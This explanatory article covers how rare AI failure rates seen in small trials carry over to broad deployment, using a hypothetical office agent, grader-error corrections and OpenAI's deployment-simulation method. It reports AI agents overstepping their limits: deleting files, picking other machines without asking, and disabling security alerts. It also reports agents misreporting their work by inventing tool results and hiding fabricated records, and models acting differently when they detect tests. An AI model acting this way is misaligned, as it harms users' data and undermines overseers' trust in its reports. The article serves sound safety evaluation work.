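# Extrapolating rare-failure safety results from small trials to broad deployment

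## Why a clean small trial says little about wide use

Before a company releases an AI system to the public, it tries the system out on a small scale. The trial may be an evaluation set (a fixed list of test prompts), a pilot with a few customers, or a beta test open to volunteers. If nothing serious goes wrong, someone has to work out what that result implies for a release in which the system will do thousands or millions of times as much work. Other fields met this problem long ago. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) mentions the accident rate of commercial aircraft and the frequency of faults in high-volume manufacturing.

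Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, handle far more queries in use than in trials. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries is one-millionth of a billion-query day. A plain-language summary of the paper by Anthropic, an AI developer, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts in the real world. The remaining failures are also likely to be rare. Dorman and colleagues point out that a freshly trained model often produces undesirable outputs, which developers then make improbable through further training and guardrails. These outputs become too rare to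 appear in testing but still appear in public use.

### An office agent and its pilot

A hypothetical software firm has built an office agent, a language model that can access a user's mail, calendar and shared folders and carries out requests such as tidying last year's project files. The firm most fears unauthorised deletion, in which the agent removes data without permission. The firm runs a pilot of 10,000 sessions, finds no unauthorised deletion, and plans a launch at 10 million sessions a month, 1,000 times as many as in the pilot. If use were spread evenly over 30 days, the agent would run 10,000 sessions every 43 minutes.

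The fear that a coding agent will destroy data is realistic. OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, has a section on data-destructive actions, because coding agents have access to file systems and other powerful tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, describes a user inside the company who authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and ran its cleanup on those. OpenAI reported that such behaviour was more frequent than with the previous model but that absolute rates remained low.

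A week later Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. OpenAI had seen destructive actions before release and had said so, so this was not a surprise after a clean trial. It does show that files can be lost repeatedly even when the failure rate is low. Estimating that rate requires more than a handful of reports. It also requires the number of sessions in which a deletion could have happened and some idea of how many users never reported theirs.

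### From a rate to a number of failures

Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts failures. For the office agent the unit is the session; for other systems it might be the query, the user-month or the mile. The failure rate, written p, is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Multiplying the rate by the exposure n gives the expected number of failures:

expected failures = p × n

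The expected number of deletions is the average over many imagined repetitions, so it need not be a whole number. Suppose the agent's true rate is 1 unauthorised deletion in 100,000 sessions. The expected number is then 0.1 in the pilot and 100 a month after launch, or a little more than three a day.

The chance of seeing at least one failure takes one more step. A single session passes without a deletion with probability 1 − p. If the sessions are independent of one another, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, which is (1 − p)^n. At least one failure happens in every other case:

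chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), so the chance of seeing no failures depends almost entirely on pn, the expected number of failures. For the pilot, that chance is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, even though the same agent will delete data about 100 times a month in wide use. The chance of a month of wide use without a deletion is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44).

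The same calculation for other possible rates looks like this:

| True failure rate | Chance that the pilot is clean | Expected deletions per month after launch | Chance of at least one in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 10,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 100 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 10 | over 99.9% |
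| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% |

The firm can dismiss a true rate of 1 in 1,000, because at that rate only about one such pilot in 22,000 would be clean. But at 1 in 100,000 and below, a clean pilot is the normal result, and in those rows deletions range from 100 a month to one every ten months. The firm cannot tell from its 10,000 sessions which of these launches it is about to approve. The worst reading would be to divide zero deletions by 10,000 sessions and record a rate of zero, because then no amount of wide use would seem to carry any risk.

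### Independence, confidence, forecasts and bounds

Two sessions are independent if, once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of the other. Real failures are often not independent. According to the account Willison quotes, the GPT-5.6 deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access and run it without a sandbox (a walled-off area that limits what a program can touch). The model tried to redefine $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to make a temporary directory, and deleted the home folder by mistake. Users with those settings were exposed to the same fault, while users with the sandbox on were at much less risk from it.

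Clustering of this kind makes a clean pilot more likely. Suppose the office agent's 10,000 pilot sessions come from 20 offices with 500 sessions each. Deletions happen only under a permission setting that 1 office in 1,000 uses, and they occur in 1 in 100 sessions at those offices. The average rate is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of a clean pilot rises from 90% to 98% because the pilot will probably include no office with that setting. The expected number of deletions after launch does not change. If each office still runs 500 sessions a month, 10 million monthly sessions means 20,000 offices, of which about 20 have the setting and lose data about five times each month.

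When a statistician states a limit on the failure rate "with 95% confidence", the 95% describes the method, which would give a correct limit in at least 95% of repeated trials. It is not the probability that the system is safe. The table above can be misread in the same way. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the pilot has a 90% chance of being clean, but a clean pilot does not make it 90% likely that the rate is 1 in 100,000. Calculating that probability would require knowing how common various failure rates were among office agents before anyone ran a pilot.

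A forecast is a best estimate, and the true rate can be higher or lower. OpenAI makes forecasts by deployment simulation, in which it takes real conversations from an earlier deployment, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write one instead. In the GPT-5.6 card, it used this method to estimate that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the family, would violate its harassment policy. Forecasts for earlier releases were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but some missed by far more. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a forecast that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7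 of every 100,000 turns. The rate after release was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

An upper bound, unlike a forecast, is the highest failure rate still compatible with the trial at a stated confidence, and it should usually lie above the true rate, often well above. Williams and colleagues also set a similar ceiling by preregistering a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. If that ceiling applied to the office agent's sessions, a failure just below it could still happen almost 300 times a month. The firm might sensibly use a forecast to decide how many people to put on its support desk, and a bound to decide whether it could tolerate the highest failure rate compatible with the pilot.

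### Four ways the carry-over goes wrong

So far we have considered only errors due to chance. In practice, extrapolating from a pilot to a launch goes wrong in four ways: the trial has too few sessions, the trial differs from the deployment, the forecasters are too optimistic, or a few failures cause most of the harm. It helps to distinguish these problems because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

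The problem in the table is a shortage of trials, which remains even when everything else about the test is right. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from exactly the same distribution, and evaluation can still miss failures because deployment has so many more queries. Whoever approves the launch should ask how high the failure rate could be without the pilot having shown it. Large tests have the same problem. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and warns that a run of a million samples is unlikely to uncover a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. By the formula above, the chance of uncovering it is just under 10%. The office pilot has the same chance of catching a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, because the expected number of failures is 0.1 in both cases. A deletion rate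 of 1 in 200,000 sessions, about the lowest rate such a simulation can measure, would mean 50 deletions a month for the office agent's users.

Running more pilot sessions does not make up for differences between the pilot and the launch. A million more sessions with the sandbox on would not have exposed a fault that occurs only when it is off. The approver needs to know which users, tasks and permissions the launch will include that the pilot did not. Pilot customers tend to be willing and well supported, and they may keep their folders in better order than most. Data from a beta test can reduce these differences, as Jones and colleagues note, but not those caused by changes over time. The model may also behave differently if it detects a test. When OpenAI used GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic as evaluation, and almost 100%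 of conversations from traditional test sets.

Extrapolating from a small trial can also make a system look less safe than it is. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI reports that models that reason a great deal about how they are being overseen respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Hard tests can also exaggerate how often a system fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoidance on an evaluation that places a user's own changes in the agent's working folder and checks whether they survive, but this does not show that it destroys data in 17% of ordinary sessions. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution about the opposite case, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

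Optimism can enter a forecast when people turn a pilot into a plan. The office agent's team, which wants to launch, may assume that users read every confirmation message and that backups always work. Each assumption may look reasonable by itself. Optimism bias is the systematic tendency of forecasts to be more favourable than what then happens. The statistical method can also make a forecast too favourable. When Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from the most dangerous query in a deployment, a simple method came out too low 72% of the time and their proposed method 34% of the time. An unbiased method would be too low half the time. An approver can test for optimism bias by checking how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out, but the record needed is often missing. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed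 its simulation pipeline too much. Where a record exists, planners can correct a new forecast with an uplift, a percentage or factor taken from past cases.

A count of failures also doesn't show how severe each one was. A hundred unauthorised deletions a month could be a hundred old drafts that users restore from the bin, or ninety-nine drafts and one firm's entire archive. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Most of what it finds is low severity, but deleting data from cloud storage without the user's approval counts as a 3. One of the GPT-5.6 deletions removed most of the files in an investor's home directory during a routine cleanup, according to the user's own report, recorded in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1671*. The approver therefore has to ask how bad the worst failure could be and whether the people affected could recover. If the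 losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the total, the average deletion is a poor guide to the damage. A pilot with no recorded deletions provides no data on how much a deletion destroys.

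## Defining the failure, the exposure and the tolerable rate

A result such as "no unauthorised deletion in 10,000 sessions" depends on what the firm counts as an unauthorised deletion, what it counts as a session and how well it checked. The firm also needs a tolerable rate to compare the result with. It should write all of this down before the pilot starts, because a team that has seen the results can pick whichever definition or rate lets the launch go ahead.

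### What counts as a failure

OpenAI tests whether its agents take destructive actions, expose sensitive data or exceed their permissions. An unauthorised deletion is both destructive and beyond the agent's permissions, and the permissions are harder to judge. A user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send Slack messages. The agent interpreted this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. This was a failure if the test is what the user meant, but not if the test is whether the instruction could be read that way. The office firm should go by what the user meant, because an archive is lost whether the agent misread the request or ignored it.

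The firm should also count attempts that a safeguard stops, separately from completed deletions. As OpenAI points out, safeguards that block actions limit what a developer can learn about how a model would act without them. A pilot with no deletions and two blocked attempts is worse news than a pilot with neither, especially if the launch version will ask for fewer confirmations.

Some studies count a failure only if it persists over several tries. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had models answer each mathematics problem several times and recorded a failure when the majority vote was wrong or tied. The vote filters out occasional errors and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong. This suits a system that votes before it answers. But the office agent acts once, and if it deleted a folder in 1 of 16 attempts at the same task, a majority vote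 would record no failure.

### The unit of exposure

Suppose that each session of the office agent takes 40 queries, meaning 40 separate calls to the model, and that each user runs 20 sessions a month. Ten million sessions then come from 500,000 users, or 25 in each of the 20,000 offices. At a true rate of 1 deletion in 100,000 sessions, the firm could describe the same 100 deletions a month in any of these ways:

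| Unit of exposure | Units in a month | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 400 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Session | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| User-month | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Office-month | 20,000 | 1 in 200 |

A failure rate of 1 in 4 million sounds negligible, but an office manager who hears 1 in 200 a month may want to take precautions, such as checking the backups. Rates per user-month or office-month are better for telling customers what to expect, but worse for comparing versions of the agent, because they also rise when people use it more.

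The per-query rate is the most misleading of these for an agent. If a new version takes on bigger jobs and needs 400 queries a session, an unchanged rate of 1 in 4 million queries means 1 deletion in 10,000 sessions, or 1,000 a month. The rate can also fall without anyone becoming safer. If an agent pads its sessions with harmless steps, such as listing the same folder twice, the same number of deletions is spread over more queries. The queries in a session also depend on one another. The agent may misread a folder name at step 12 and delete the folder at step 30, so a test that presents each query alone could miss the fault.

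Aviation has the same choice of units. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident statistics are given per million flights, departures or flight hours, and prefers hours because time exposed to risk relates best to people's lives. Safety engineers also use at-risk time, the period in which a given failure could affect the aircraft. The equivalent for the office agent is a session in which it has permission to delete. If 30% of sessions have that permission, a rate of 1 in 100,000 over all sessions is 1 in 30,000 over sessions with the permission. A launch that gave the permission to 60% of sessions would double the overall rate with no change in the agent. The firm should therefore keep the session as its main unit and record each session's permissions.

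### A rate, any failure at all, or expected harm

A limit on the rate is enough for failures that are frequent and easy to repair. If the agent sometimes puts a draft in the bin without asking, the user can restore it, and with a limit of 1 in 10,000 sessions, the firm can expect up to 1,000 such cases a month.

For the permanent loss of an office's whole archive, which the firm wants never to happen, it makes more sense to limit the chance of even one failure over a stated period. Suppose the firm will accept a 1% chance of any such loss in a year. A year of wide use is 120 million sessions, so by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n the tolerable rate is about 1 in 12 billion sessions. If use doubles, the tolerable rate halves, which teams can easily forget when they carry over a per-session limit from a smaller product.

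Expected harm puts minor and serious failures on one scale. The firm multiplies the expected number of failures of each kind by the average loss per failure, then adds the results. If 99 lost drafts cost users $20 each and one lost archive costs $200,000, the archive accounts for 99% of the month's harm, although it is 1% of the deletions. Expected harm is a good way to decide which fault to fix first but a poor way to limit catastrophes. A certain loss of $200,000 a month and a 1-in-1,000 monthly chance of losing $200 million have the same expected value, but only the $200 million loss is likely to bankrupt the firm.

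*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal to bring AI developers' practice closer to that of other hazardous industries, recommends stating risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. For harms that are hard to price, it suggests limiting the probability of a scenario described in words, as the 1% limit on losing an archive does.

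### How aviation and industrial regulators set their limits

FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on aircraft systems, sorts failures into classes by their effects and allows each class a different average probability per flight hour:

| Severity class | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
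| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

Each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter. The FAA requires that a catastrophic failure should not be expected to occur even once in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type, and the hourly limit expresses this as a rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. At a rate of 1 in a billion per hour, the chance of at least one such failure in that fleet is about 9%.

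The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems. They concluded that all systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures, a convenient round number, and gave each a hundredth of the allowance, or one in a billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the figure because the safety achieved in service has remained acceptable.

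The office firm could likewise divide its total limit into shares. If the agent can lose an archive in ten different ways, each way needs a limit ten times stricter than the total. The firm should also adopt the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its estimated probability. Here, that means keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach. The FAA warns that meeting the numerical limit is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

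Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the person-year as its unit for the risk of death. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the limit of tolerable risk at 1 death per 1,000 workers a year, and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, employers must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site, the limit is 1 in 5,000 a year, based on what government ministers had judged just tolerable for the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames.

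HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. Domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s but still caused public concern, partly because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, likewise treats its targets for radiation accidents as reference levels rather than legal limits, and derived them from public inquiries and policy statements. In each of these fields the number came from accident records and public argument, and no statistical method could have supplied it.

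### Numerical limits for AI

AI developers have published very little that quantifies the risk they would tolerate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the safety policies of 12 companies and found none that stated its risk tolerance as probability times severity. OpenAI's policy defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but left unclear how likely such an outcome would have to be for the company to refuse the risk. No company set the kind of measurable threshold for its safeguards that the reviewers had in mind, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

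xAI, which develops the Grok models, came closest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records two numerical thresholds in its policy. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of honesty. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called these thresholds near-meaningless and argued that meeting them is little evidence of safety. They are certainly not tolerable rates in the sense used here, because a pass mark on a fixed set of questions says nothing about how often people will ask such questions or what harm an answer would do. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, refers to acceptance criteria with a margin of security, but its passage on accepting risk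 gives no figure.

In its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes the gap to the difficulty of reliably estimating risk for systems with so many uses, whereas aviation regulators could draw on empirical data. That is a fair reason not to invent a probability of catastrophe, but a weaker one in the case of deleted files, which a company can count. Regulation may not fill the gap, because the EU's code of practice and California's SB-53 both work through frameworks that the companies write themselves, according to Stelling and colleagues.

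The office firm therefore has to choose its own limit. Suppose it decides, after talking to customers, that it could put right 10 unauthorised deletions a month. Its tolerable rate is then 1 in 1 million sessions, with the stricter limit of 1 in 12 billion for the loss of an archive. Writing both limits down at least makes it visible if someone later relaxes them. A later section covers whether a pilot of 10,000 sessions is large enough to show that the agent meets either limit.

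### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the firm knows which sessions contained a deletion. But nobody will read 10 million sessions a month, so a grader, probably another language model, will have to sort them. Two rates describe how accurate the grader is. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of good sessions it flags.

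Take a grader that catches 80% of deletions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good sessions. With a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a month of wide use looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a deletion | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good sessions | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 | about 9,999,900 |

Only 80 of about 10,080 flags are real, which is under 1%. Counting every flag as a failure would give a rate of about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. Good sessions outnumber deletions by 100,000 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them produces far more false flags than real ones. In the pilot, the same grader would raise about ten false flags. It would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of raising no flags at all, so if the firm's pilot produced none, that would not be reassuring, because a broken grader would be a more likely explanation.

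A benchmark's answer key is also a grader. Kim and colleagues estimated that two models failed on 0.025% and 0.061% of the variants of one problem. If the key had been wrong for 0.1% of the answers, both models would have had more false failures than real ones.

If the firm knows s and f, it can correct for them. Flags come from the share p of sessions with a deletion, at rate s, and from the remaining share 1 − p, at rate f. The observed flag rate q is therefore

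q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 0.100799%, and the formula gives exactly 1 in 100,000. Epidemiologists use the same correction to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

When failures are rare, q and f are almost equal, so the estimate depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers. Suppose the grader's real false-positive rate is 0.11% but the firm believes it is 0.1%. The formula then gives a deletion rate of about 1 in 7,400, more than 13 times too high. If the real false-positive rate is 0.09%, the formula gives a negative deletion rate. If the true failure rate were 5%, the same error would shift the estimate by only about 0.01 percentage points.

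More data would be of limited help. To keep this source of error within half the true rate, the firm would have to know f to within about 4 in a million. Getting even the standard error down to that size would take roughly 60 million good sessions with verified labels, six times the monthly use. If the firm knew s and f perfectly, the number of false flags would still vary by about 100 from month to month through chance alone, compared with 80 real flags.

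### Re-checking the flags and sampling the rest

A better remedy is to have people review all 10,080 flagged sessions. At three minutes each, this takes about 500 hours and leaves the 80 real deletions. The first check's false-positive rate then drops out of the calculation, provided that the review is much more accurate than the first check. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the false flags, they would add 100 false deletions to the 80 real ones. They should decide from file logs and the user's account rather than by rereading the transcript.

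The 20 missed deletions are harder to find because they are spread across almost 10 million unflagged sessions, about 1 in every 500,000. A random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.02 of them on average, so it would very probably contain none. Even if the grader had missed 200, the sample would probably contain none. The firm would do better to sample sessions where deletions can occur. Suppose the agent issued a delete command in 100,000 of the unflagged sessions, and all the missed deletions are among these. A sample of 10,000 from this group would contain 2 on average. Each case found represents 10 in the group, so finding 2 gives an estimate of 20 missed deletions and a total of 100. The firm should still sample some of the other sessions, in case files can be deleted without a delete command.

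The firm could also stage several hundred deletions in test accounts and see how many the grader catches. If it catches 80%, dividing the 80 confirmed cases by 0.8 again gives 100. This works only if real deletions are as easy to spot as staged ones, and some will be harder. In its adversarial tests, OpenAI found models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. A grader that looks for missing files would pass such a session, and one that reads the model's reasoning may also pass it if the reasoning omits the deletion.

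## Making the trial resemble the deployment

Even with a perfect grader, the office firm's pilot measures only how often the agent deletes data in the kinds of session the pilot includes. The launch will have a different mix of sessions. This change, known as distribution shift, can raise the overall failure rate even if the agent stays the same.

Suppose the agent makes unauthorised deletions only in shared folders, in 1 of every 10,000 sessions there. Shared folders account for 10% of sessions at launch, so the overall rate is 1 in 100,000 and the firm can expect 100 deletions a month. In the pilot, shared folders account for only 1% of sessions, because most volunteers try the agent on their own files first. The pilot's true rate is then 1 in 1 million, which is the firm's tolerable rate. Even a pilot big enough to measure that rate precisely would suggest that the agent just passes, although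 the rate at launch will be ten times the limit.

The overall rate is a weighted average. If w is the share of sessions in shared folders, a the failure rate there and b the failure rate elsewhere, then

overall rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

The firm can estimate w before launch, without observing any failures, by asking customers how they store their files. It could then reweight the pilot's results to match. But only 100 of the pilot's sessions took place in shared folders, and each would count as ten, so a single deletion among them would raise the estimate from zero to 1 in 1,000. It would be better to recruit customers until 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions take place in shared folders. Neither method can correct for a difference between the pilot and the deployment that nobody recorded.

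### What differs between a trial and wide use

Trial users are seldom typical, since the firm picks them or they volunteer (a later section deals with pilots run at favourable sites). Test prompts are even less typical, because developers write them by hand, generate them with another model, or pick real prompts that have caused trouble before.

Difficult prompts help testers find a failure, but they are a poor way to measure how often it will happen in deployment. If the office agent deletes the wrong folder in 2% of staged situations, the firm still needs to know how often such situations arise in real use, which the staged test doesn't measure. If they arise in 1 in 2,000 sessions, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000 sessions, but if they arise in 1 in 200, it is 1 in 10,000.

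Tools, permissions and task length also change between trial and launch. In 2026 OpenAI paused its staff's use of a long-running model after several incidents, and turned the failures it observed into new evaluations. Improving the model on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. OpenAI advises that evaluations should match real tasks in length as well as in kind.

Users change how they behave as they get used to a system. In the pilot, people may read every confirmation message and stop 90 of every 100 mistaken deletions. If they stop only 50 a few months later because they have grown used to the agent, 50 go through instead of 10. Unauthorised deletions rise fivefold, even though the agent proposes mistaken ones no more often. Users who trust the agent may also give it bigger jobs. Some changes in behaviour reduce the risk, because a person who has lost a folder will probably word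 the next request more carefully. A two-week pilot will miss most of these changes, whether they raise or lower the risk.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation removes several of these differences at once by taking the test material from real use. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample. From recent conversations with the old model, they pick user messages at random, each with the same chance. They keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and discard everything after it.
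2. Regenerate. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Audit. An automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Forecast. The team adds any new kind to its list and freezes the instructions for each grader. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast for that behaviour.
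5. Re-measure. After release, the same graders run on real conversations with the new model. The team then checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each behaviour became more or less common as forecast, and how close the rates were.

Freezing the graders prevents anyone from adjusting the definition of a failure to fit the forecast, but it also preserves the graders' errors. If a grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast can closely match the rate measured after release while both are half the true rate.

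The simulation stops after one reply. If the new model answers differently from the old one, a real user would have responded differently too, but the method does not simulate that response. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement. For the office agent, however, the firm should replay the whole session rather than a single step. A replay that began just before a deletion, after the old version had read the folder's name correctly, would not reveal a new version's tendency to misread it.

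The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The team tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool. The sample left out traffic from business customers, the programming interface that other companies build on, and the coding agent Codex, as well as any conversation with an attached file. A firm deploying an office agent would need data from these excluded sources.

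Only the GPT-5.4 figures are strictly forecasts, because the team analysed the earlier releases in retrospect. It registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and replaced them on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore could not have tuned the second set to the outcomes, but OpenAI did not have those numbers when it decided to release the model.

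### How the forecasts compared with simpler guesses

Williams and colleagues first tested whether deployment simulation could predict which behaviours would become more common. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours that both methods covered and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for challenging prompts.

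Three of the six misses for challenging prompts concern extremism. No model gave an extremist reply to that test set, so the scores were tied at zero and could not indicate a direction. Without those three cases, deployment simulation gets the direction right in 9 of 10 cases and challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the totals are 20 and 16. Deployment simulation is still ahead, but by less than in the headline figures, and nobody can know before release which behaviours will have changed a lot.

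A cruder method, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did better. Deployment simulation was more accurate than this method for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

Six of the 20 categories show how both methods succeed and fail. The rates are per 100,000 turns:

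| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

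In the first row, the simulation forecast the threefold rise almost exactly, and relying on the old rate would have missed it. For invented facts, the simulation predicted that the problem would halve, but it got worse. For the browser trick, the simulation was off by the factor of 21 mentioned earlier, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about 3.

The simulation was a better predictor than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This makes it more useful for warning of a large change than for replacing the old rate. If the office firm replays its saved sessions with a new version and deletions triple, it should investigate, even if it doesn't trust the exact figure.

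The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, but a correlation this high doesn't require accurate forecasts. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any method that can tell common behaviours from rare ones will correlate well, even if it is often wrong by a factor of two.

The team also found two errors in its comparisons after it had seen the outcomes. One was entering GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a much worse guide than it was. Before the corrections, the p-value against the old rate was 0.20. The evidence for the advantage over challenging prompts in forecasting rates also weakened, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and the team says the 0.047 result should not count as confirmatory.

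### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulated environment after its release. The model and the users were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the environment. They also compared these replies with the ones GPT-5.4 had written to GPT-5.2's users in the same environment. Any difference had to come from the conversations.

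The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on the browser trick. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that it generated the test replies with different software from the live product, and has since fixed this. The two kinds of error can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

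A developer can look for errors of this kind before the release because it already knows how often the old model fails in real use. In simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 turns, compared with 56.0 in real use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was also too low, at 36.5 compared with 63.4. Developers can use the ratios of real to forecast rates to calculate an uplift, which a later section covers.

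Changes in traffic mattered less here, though the four releases were closely related and followed one another within months. Even so, a single model's rates changed from week to week. For the typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The authors now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations. They add that changes such as world events, the season, and new tools from other companies could make old conversations misleading.

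### Simulating an agent's tools

A chatbot's next reply depends mostly on the conversation so far, but an agent's next action also depends on files, web services and the output of its last command. Developers cannot easily recreate all of these as they were, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage they are trying to forecast.

OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. When the new agent issues a command, the second model writes a plausible response. It can consult the tool outputs from the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only versions of network services.

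In a test of realism, a third model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools, it also misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use.

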